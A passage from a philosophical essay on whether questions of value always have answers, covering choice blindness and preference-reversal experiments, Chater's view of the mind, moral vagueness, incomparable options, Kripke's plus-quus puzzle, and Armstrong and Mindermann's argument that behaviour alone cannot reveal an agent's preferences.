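Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Half rated general principles and the rest rated current controversies. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

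When participants turned back to the first page to explain some of their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come off the page and stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed versions of two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to.

Participants corrected only about 47% of these reversals, typically by saying they must have misread the question, and 69% of them accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts, and all three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued at least once for the opposite of the opinion they had just given.

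People with stronger opinions on a statement corrected its reversal more often. But even when they had marked 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who described their moral opinions in general as strong did no better than anyone else.

This technique comes from an earlier experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then, after the photographs were swapped, explained their choice while holding the one they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they did not notice 87% of the swaps when they happened. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in such experiments can start to like the rejected option more within seconds.

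The moral version is disturbing, but it can be explained without assuming that people have no values. Suppose Marta's brother finds a form on which he seems to have agreed that doctors may lie to patients. He trusts his own handwriting and has found both sides persuasive, so he can easily explain why kindness might matter more. He evidently has no firm view about lying, but he may still have cared about both honesty and kindness for years.

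*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) found some evidence that people retain something of their original opinions. Argentine participants were less confident in the reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. If they had been forming their opinions from nothing each time, it isn't clear why their confidence would have differed.

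### Philosophers are no steadier

In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether people give inconsistent answers because they haven't thought enough about the questions. They studied 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities.

Some of their cases involved a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two acts the same way. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also affected which general principles they later endorsed, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

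In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Neither the pause nor expertise reduced the effects of order or wording. Even philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the question showed effects just as large.

However, differences between groups can make individuals look less steady than they are. Suppose 70% of the philosophers who saw one order judged the acts alike, compared with 55% of those who saw the other. The order might have changed the answers of as few as 15 in every 100 philosophers, though the experiment can't show which ones.

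### Chater's conclusion and the missing premise

In his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people have no hidden beliefs, motives or values beneath their conscious thoughts. He compares a person to Anna Karenina. Because Tolstoy invented her, there is no fact about what she really wanted when she threw herself under the train beyond what he wrote. Chater thinks that people are also inventing when they explain their own lives, and that they stay fairly consistent because they remember earlier inventions and build on them, as judges follow precedents.

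If Chater is right, Marta came up with a new interpretation of herself during her illness and then lived by it, rather than discovering that she had loved teaching all along.

The experiments support a conclusion this strong only with help from further premises:

1. Irrelevant features of a question change people's answers about what they value.
2. If people had a value to report, those features would not change their answers.
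3. So people have no value to report.
4. If people have no value to report, there is no value to find.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which assumes that people can identify their own values accurately. If they can't, their answers could vary even though they have definite values, just as a bathroom scale might show 70 kilos on tiles and 66 on carpet for the same person.

The last step also needs support, because a value might be a pattern in what someone does, enjoys and regrets, rather than a stored answer. Marta could have looked forward to her Thursdays for years without forming an opinion about them. Chater can reply that such patterns are nothing like the deep motives people imagine. That may be true, but a pattern could still make Marta's sincere answer about herself wrong.

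Precedents also weaken his conclusion. Suppose Marta first said she loved teaching because of something she read in a magazine, and then spent ten years acting on it. The value may have begun arbitrarily, but after those ten years there is plenty to find out about it.

### Real preferences and unreliable measurements

Random error can produce surprising inconsistencies. Suppose everyone values a coin toss for $30 at exactly $15, and so prefers it to $14 for certain. If people's errors when choosing between the two follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $8, about 45% will take the $14. If their errors when naming a price for the toss have a standard deviation of only $2, about 31% will price it below $14. People therefore look more cautious when choosing, although their preferences are the same in both tasks.

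*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to reassess the experiments on choosing and pricing. It collects 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies. In 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, people seemed to favour the safer option more when choosing than when pricing.

But the two percentages can differ even when preferences are stable. Even under the researchers' strictest assumptions about error and about differences between people, both percentages only have to be on the same side of 50%. Only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones clearly failed this test.

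Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment might also pass this test. Their students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, and 51% is too close to half to count as a failure. The test therefore seems lenient. The student who gave the same ranking in every round of each task doesn't look like someone making random errors, although the experimenter had reminded him of his earlier choices. Students in the first experiment rated their preferences as strong, at about 3 out of 4, whether or not they reversed.

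O'Donoghue and colleagues could test the newer data better because the same people had both chosen and priced. They divided the experiments into 84 groups and estimated the average preference that each method implied. The two estimates differed in 77% of the groups under one statistical approach and 82% under another. When the comparison was between a certain sum and a bet, people tended to be more cautious in choosing if the bet had two possible outcomes, but more cautious in pricing if it had three.

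This is good evidence against a single preference measured with purely random error. It doesn't rule out a single preference that each method distorts in its own way, as two badly made scales might give different weights for the same person. O'Donoghue and colleagues also warn that their statistical assumptions might be wrong, and the stated prices were less symmetrical than some of their tests assume. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the type of question and randomness in people's choices.

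### Does practice reveal a preference?

In 1996 Charles Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to discredit the psychologists, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people answer impulsively when a task is new to them, but that with practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, they find out what they want and their answers become consistent. On this view, many laboratory experiments test people before they have learned their own preferences.

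Some evidence supports him. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied how payment, repetition and feedback affect reversals, both in markets and outside them. Reversals became less common when people priced the bets repeatedly in auctions.

But people in an auction can also copy each other. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bidders' valuations moved towards the previous round's price. If everyone's bids approach $8 because the last price was $8, they may be learning what other people will pay rather than what the item is worth to them. Ariely and colleagues also concluded that experience with a good did not reduce the effect of arbitrary anchors.

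Plott's hypothesis is harder to apply to morality. Someone who buys a bad wine finds out when they drink it, but a philosopher who misjudges a trolley problem gets no such feedback. The failure of expertise to protect philosophers therefore counts against the view that moral reflection alone can do what practice does in a market, but it is not a decisive objection to Plott.

### Values that last for years

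People's broad values seem much steadier than the prices they say they would pay for keyboards. Psychologists often measure these values by asking people how important they consider goals such as helping others, staying safe or being independent. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed thousands of New Zealand adults for three years and found that people who rated a value higher than others did at the start mostly still did so at the end.

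This stability is compatible with the experiments, because broad values don't settle many specific choices. A philosopher could care for forty years about saving lives and still be unsure whether to push someone in front of a trolley to save several others.

Stable preferences don't refute Chater, since a person's first answer could be an accident and the later ones could follow from it. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes how the influence of an arbitrary anchor can persist through a long series of decisions and look like a settled preference. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* similarly describes preferences as malleable until a first decision "imprints" them.

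### An experiment that would help

Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving people high or low anchors for a product they will use for months, such as a keyboard, without showing them what anyone else is paying. If the anchors only distorted people's reports of a real preference, the two groups' valuations should converge as people used the product, and people's choices should come to agree with the prices they give. If the first answer created the preference, the groups' valuations should stay different, which would be a small case of path dependence.

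Neither result would be conclusive. A persistent gap could come from a bias that never wears off. If the groups converged, using the keyboard might have given everyone a preference they hadn't had before.

The best additional evidence would be data collected before anyone asked the question. Researchers could record how people spent their time, what they gave up and what they complained about missing, then use this to predict the answers they would settle on months later. If the predictions were accurate whichever anchor people had seen, it would be hard to argue that the question had created the preference.

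## Questions of value that may have no answer

Suppose researchers had followed Marta for years and could predict every choice she would ever make. They might still be unable to say whether she valued teaching more than her garden, even if they had missed nothing. The words in the question might be too vague, or the two things might be impossible to rank. Everything about Marta might also fit several different sets of values equally well.

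### Looking away for 40 seconds

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, describes a father watching his two-year-old daughter play in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. It is hard to believe that 31 seconds would be fine and 32 would be wrong, but if one more second never makes a difference, he may look away all afternoon. She also considers cutting off someone's arm to save other people, which she takes to be wrong if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion. Doubling one life thirty times gives more than a billion, and it is hard to say which doubling makes the act permissible.

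In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty gives the example of a zygote growing in an artificial incubator. At some stage most people would give it a higher moral status than a cat, but it seems odd to look for the exact millisecond when this happens.

One way to handle such cases is supervaluation, which counts a claim as true only if it holds under every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Suppose the acceptable limits on Darryl's glance run from 20 to 60 seconds. "He may look away for 10 seconds" is then true, because it holds for every limit in that range. "He may look away for two minutes" is false. "He may look away for 40 seconds" is neither, because it holds for some limits and not for others.

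However, "Either he may look away for 40 seconds or he may not" is true, because it holds wherever the limit is set. Marta's brother can therefore again use the argument for ringing the patient's daughter, which a strict constructivist had to give up. The drawback is that "There is a longest permissible glance" is also true, even though no particular length is the longest.

### Is the vagueness in the words?

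Supervaluation fits most naturally with the idea that vagueness is a feature of language. In 1924 James Hutton Kidd bred an apple whose colour is between red and orange. He couldn't decide which to call it, so he named the apple Kidd's Orange Red. Schoenfield points out that nobody will worry about whether the apple is red or orange, because only the use of a word is at stake.

People do agonise over moral borderline cases. In Schoenfield's main example, Cheryl is 150 days pregnant, and she and her partner would have to miss a holiday if she had the baby. They agonise over whether an abortion for this reason would be permissible. A linguist then brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They study the data and discover that every acceptable way of making the word precise allows the abortion. If small changes in usage change what "permissible" refers to, as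 they do for "red" and "bald", then the survey has answered their question. Schoenfield thinks a moral realist can't accept that a survey could do this.

A realist could say that small changes in usage don't change what "permissible" refers to, because it refers to whatever property matters most for deciding how to act. But if exactly one property fits that description, the word isn't vague. If several fit equally well, and agreement about usage wouldn't narrow them down, then people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language would still face borderline cases. Schoenfield concludes that if a strong form of moral realism is true and morality is vague, the vagueness is in the world.

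Timothy Williamson thinks every vague word has a sharp limit that nobody can know. Perhaps a man is bald if he has fewer than 3,832 hairs. Someone who guessed this number would be right only by luck, because they would have made the same guess if people had used the word slightly differently and the limit had been 3,831. Schoenfield objects that this explanation also makes the limit depend on usage, so for moral words it raises the problem of the linguist again. Realists can still say that there is a sharp moral line whose location people don't know, just as they don't know the number of stars. Schoenfield thinks this amounts to denying that morality is vague.

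*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) argues that Schoenfield wrongly assumes linguistic data could settle a moral borderline case. Cheryl would have learned nothing useful if the survey had found usage to be divided. But Schoenfield needs only one case in which a survey would settle something people had agonised over, and the view that vagueness is in language seems to allow for that. In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022), Hawthorne defends a view like Williamson's against several recent objections.

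If Williamson's view of vagueness is right about morality, every moral question has an answer, but we cannot know some of the answers. If Schoenfield is right, realists have to accept that some moral questions have no answer. Idealising subjectivists and constructivists need to worry less about where the vagueness comes from. They already think that what is right for Cheryl depends on attitudes, so a study of how *she* would draw the line might be quite relevant.

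### A slightly better salary

Some options seem impossible to rank even when the words are clear. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody imagines someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Law offers more money, higher status and holidays in Majorca, while philosophy offers lazy mornings and freedom to work on what she likes. Suppose she is sure she would succeed at either, and after much thought finds neither career better. The law firm then offers her another £500 a year. She would prefer to have the money, but it doesn't settle her choice.

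Philosophers call the reasoning that follows the small improvement argument:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £500 is not better than philosophy.
4. If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

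Bales, Cohen and Handfield give a grimmer version in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A flood is about to kill your mother, an avalanche is about to kill your father, and you can save only one of them. The government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. If saving your mother and saving your father were equally good, the counselling would break the tie and you ought to save your father, but hardly anyone would think so.

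Some invented scores illustrate a possible explanation. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 4 for independence, and philosophy scores 4 and 8. The woman thinks independence deserves a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to income. At 0.4, law wins by 6.4 to 5.6. At 0.6, philosophy wins by the same margin. If the £500 raises law's income score to 8.2, law still wins at 0.4 and loses at 0.6. Only a raise that lifted law's income score above 10 would make law better at every weight in her range.

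Perhaps one of these weights is correct and she doesn't know which. Her ignorance would explain why a small raise doesn't tell her which career is better. This explanation is less convincing in simple cases. Someone who has just drunk a cup of tea and a cup of coffee may find neither nicer, and may also find that they still wouldn't prefer the coffee if it were slightly better. It's unclear what else they would need to find out.

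John Broome argued in 1997 that the word "better" is vague. On this view, any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is an acceptable way to make it precise. The first premise of the argument is then neither true nor false, because law is better at some of these weights but not at others.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) thinks the options in some hard choices are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She rejects both the view that people don't know how the options compare and the view that the options can't be compared. An earlier argument of hers, roughly, starts with a good career in law and a good career in philosophy, where neither is better and they aren't equal. A dreadful career in philosophy is plainly worse than the one in law, so those two are comparable. The dreadful career could be improved in tiny steps until it became the good one. If a tiny step can't make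 two comparable careers incomparable, the two good careers must also be comparable, by a relation other than better, worse or equally good.

This argument relies on a premise much like "one more second never makes a difference", which would let Darryl ignore his daughter all afternoon. Broome's explanation doesn't need a fourth relation, and it accounts for the blurred edges of the range in which people can't decide. But Schoenfield's linguist example shows a weakness in it. A survey about the word "better" would not help the woman choosing a career, just as one about "permissible" should not help Cheryl.

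Some unranked pairs may be ranked later. London and Mohseni cite the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between conflicts that people haven't had time to resolve and conflicts in which no single rate of exchange between the values exists. They add that some moral theories forbid the exchange. For example, Kantians hold that treating a person as having a price violates that person's dignity, so a father's refusal to say how much money his daughter is worth doesn't show that there is an amount he doesn't know.

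Bales and colleagues also argue that some gaps are inevitable, because people have finite minds and there are infinitely many possible outcomes to compare. But finiteness alone doesn't guarantee gaps. A pocket calculator is finite, yet it follows a rule that gives answers to sums nobody has ever entered. People might likewise have a rule that covers outcomes they have never considered, provided there is a fact about which rule it is.

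### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke raised a puzzle about what such a fact could be. Suppose a woman has done many additions, all with numbers below 57. Kripke invents a rule called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. She now works out 68 + 57 and says 125. Her earlier calculations fit quus as well as plus, so the puzzle is what makes 125, rather than 5, the right answer by her own rule.

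She might say that she always meant to count two groups together, but someone can ask what makes it true that she meant "count" and not a variant that changes at 57. She could also point out that she was always disposed to say 125. But people are disposed to make mistakes too. If her rule were whatever she was disposed to say, she could never get a sum wrong, just as Yudkowsky's second calculator is correct whatever it displays.

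The same puzzle applies to values. David Lewis gave the example of a desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. A man born on a Monday has probably never done anything that shows whether he has this desire or simply wants a long life.

Lewis answered that the correct interpretation of a person is, roughly, the one that best fits what they do while making them as reasonable as possible. He thought this charity was part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just a good way to guess them. Addition is also a more natural operation than quus, which counts in its favor. So the man has the ordinary desire, even if no separate item in his head rules out the strange one.

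This seems the best answer available, but the charity must have a limit. If interpreters always attributed to people the most reasonable values they could, nobody would count as valuing cruelty, however cruelly they behaved.

### The perfectly perverse Marta

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper for computer scientists who want machines to learn people's goals by watching their behavior. They suppose that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to explain that behavior by a goal together with a method of reasoning that turns the goal into actions.

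"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any behaviour and any goal, some method of reasoning leads from that goal to that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a method that ignores the goal and always produces the behaviour is enough. So without assumptions about how people reason, observing their behaviour can't rule out any goal. Whatever a machine then does on a person's behalf, the person might have a goal by which its choices fall short of the best possible choices by at least half as much as the worst possible choices would.

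Here are two explanations of why Marta spends a Thursday afternoon with her trainees:

| What she could do | Score under goal R | Score under goal −R |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the trainees | 5 | −5 |
| Work on a case | 3 | −3 |
| Go home | 1 | −1 |

If Marta is a perfect reasoner with goal R, she picks the option with the highest score and teaches. If she is a perfectly perverse reasoner with goal −R, she picks the option with the lowest score and also teaches. The two explanations predict the same choice in every other situation she could face. Under the second explanation, she hates teaching more than anything else and always does what she least wants. Her telling her sister that she loves teaching can't show which explanation is right, because speaking is behaviour too, and a perverse reasoner would say the same thing.

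Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn a program for the sensible Marta into one for the perverse Marta by adding a short instruction that reverses both the goal and the method, so the second program is hardly longer than the first.

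Other absurd explanations may be even simpler than the sensible one. Marta might want nothing and just behave as she does. Or she might be perfectly rational, with the single goal of doing whatever she does at each moment. A program for either needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include where she goes wrong and by how much. In the experiment with social security numbers, it would include how many dollars the irrelevant number added to each student's offer, which a list of the offers doesn't show.

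Armstrong and Mindermann present this last point as a conjecture, and they acknowledge that a program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language also matters for the perverse Marta. Under a common rule for turning length into probability, ten extra binary digits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely, so a program that is "hardly longer" could still be much less likely. But a different language might make the perverse program the shorter one, and Marta's behaviour can't settle which language to use.

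To exclude the absurd explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and Lewis's charity is one. Another might be that people usually get what they want when the task is easy, which rules out the perverse Marta, who never gets what she wants. A third might be that regret is a sign of a mistake, so if Marta regrets the Thursdays she cancelled, this is evidence that she wanted to teach. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that they must share assumptions of this kind.

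The theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't settle what a person values, but other facts might. What Marta enjoys could help settle what she values, though an observer would have to assume that enjoying something is a sign of valuing it. If Lewis is right that the principle of charity is part of what defines having values, the perverse Marta is not a real possibility.

Less absurd rival interpretations are harder to exclude. Marta and her sister give different accounts of Marta's eighteen years at the firm, and both accounts make her fairly reasonable. If no further fact favours either account, supervaluation can be applied to interpretations of people as well as to meanings of words. "Marta cared about her trainees" is then true if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. If "Marta cared more about her trainees than about her cases" is true on some acceptable interpretations and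 false on others, the question of whether she did has no answer.

### Two holidays and $20

People still have to choose when there is no answer. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things and still have none after a small improvement to either. In Doody's version of Hare's puzzle, the two things are vouchers for a skiing holiday and a beach holiday. Someone tosses a coin to decide which voucher goes into a large box and which into a regular one, then adds $20 to the large box. You have to pick a box without looking inside.

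| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | Skiing and $20 | Beach and $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

It seems obvious that you should take the large box. Both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday, but only the large one comes with $20. As Hare argues, you have a reason to take the large box, and any reason to take the regular one applies equally to the large one.

Bales and colleagues disagree. They think you may choose an option if, however things turn out, its result is no worse than the alternative's. If the coin landed heads, the regular box contains the beach holiday, which you don't consider worse than skiing and $20. If it landed tails, the box contains the skiing holiday, which you don't consider worse than the beach and $20. So, on their view, you may take the regular box and leave the money.

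Doody shows that their principle, which lets you leave the money, conflicts with others that seem just as plausible. Without the $20, the two boxes offer the same prizes with the same chances, so you should be indifferent between them. Adding $20 makes the large box better than it was, whichever way the coin landed. Anything better than one of two equally good options should also be better than the other, so you should prefer the large box with the $20 to the regular box. Anyone who accepts this reasoning has to reject the principle.

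The practical disagreement is small, because both sides allow you to take the large box. Hare's side seems more convincing if you imagine playing 100 times. You would get about 50 holidays of each kind with either box, but always taking the large one would also get you $2,000.

Now suppose you can see the prizes and must choose between skiing with $20 and the beach without it. If neither holiday is better, you may choose the beach. But suppose one holiday *is* better for you by 100 points, you think it's equally likely to be either, and $20 is worth 1 point. Skiing with the $20 is then either 101 points better or 99 points worse, so it is better by 1 point on average. If you maximise expected value, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend for moral uncertainty, you should go skiing. You might also want to read more about the resorts first, which would be pointless if you already knew everything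 relevant and there was still no answer.

This difference matters for Marta's sister if her 20% is only the share of reasonable ways of reflecting that would lead her to care greatly about animals, rather than a probability. Neither the meat nor the vegetables would then be the worse choice under every one of those ways of reflecting. If the principle that Bales and colleagues defend extends to such cases, she may order either dish.

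If it is neither true nor false that Darryl may look away for 40 seconds, then it isn't true that he may. He can avoid the problem by looking back after ten seconds, but Cheryl might not have a similar option.

People with unranked options also have to be careful over a series of choices. Someone with a skiing voucher might swap it for a beach voucher, pay ten cents for a slightly better beach voucher, and then swap that for the original skiing voucher. They would then have what they started with, minus ten cents. Unlike the traveller who preferred each city to the next in a circle, this person doesn't prefer every swap and can refuse some of them. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. Bales and colleagues suggest that making plans or remembering past choices might help.

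### How many gaps the claim can survive

If even one question of value has no answer, the strong version of the original claim is false, because it covers every question of value. The weaker version covers only some, so it could be true even if many questions have no answer. Similarly, someone who thinks the continuum hypothesis has no answer can still be certain that 1,957 isn't prime. Constructivists already accept that a question of value has no answer when a person's standpoint favours neither option.

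But with enough gaps, the weaker version would be true and hardly worth stating. In the example of the two careers, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 leave the choice open until law's income score passes 10. If every weight from 0 to 1 were acceptable, no salary could make law better, because at a weight of 1 income wouldn't count. One career would be better than another only if it were at least as good in both respects and better in one, which is true of few real choices. If the perverse interpretation of Marta were also acceptable, it would not even be true that Marta liked teaching. So the claim is worth stating only if some weights and interpretations are unacceptable, and not merely unpopular.

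If some questions of value have no answer, lasting doubt is also weaker evidence of an answer we haven't found. A woman who can't choose between law and philosophy may already know everything there is to know about which is better for her. Even if there is no answer, she would be wrong to insist that law is better, or to conclude that she might as well take a job she would hate because nothing ranks those two careers.
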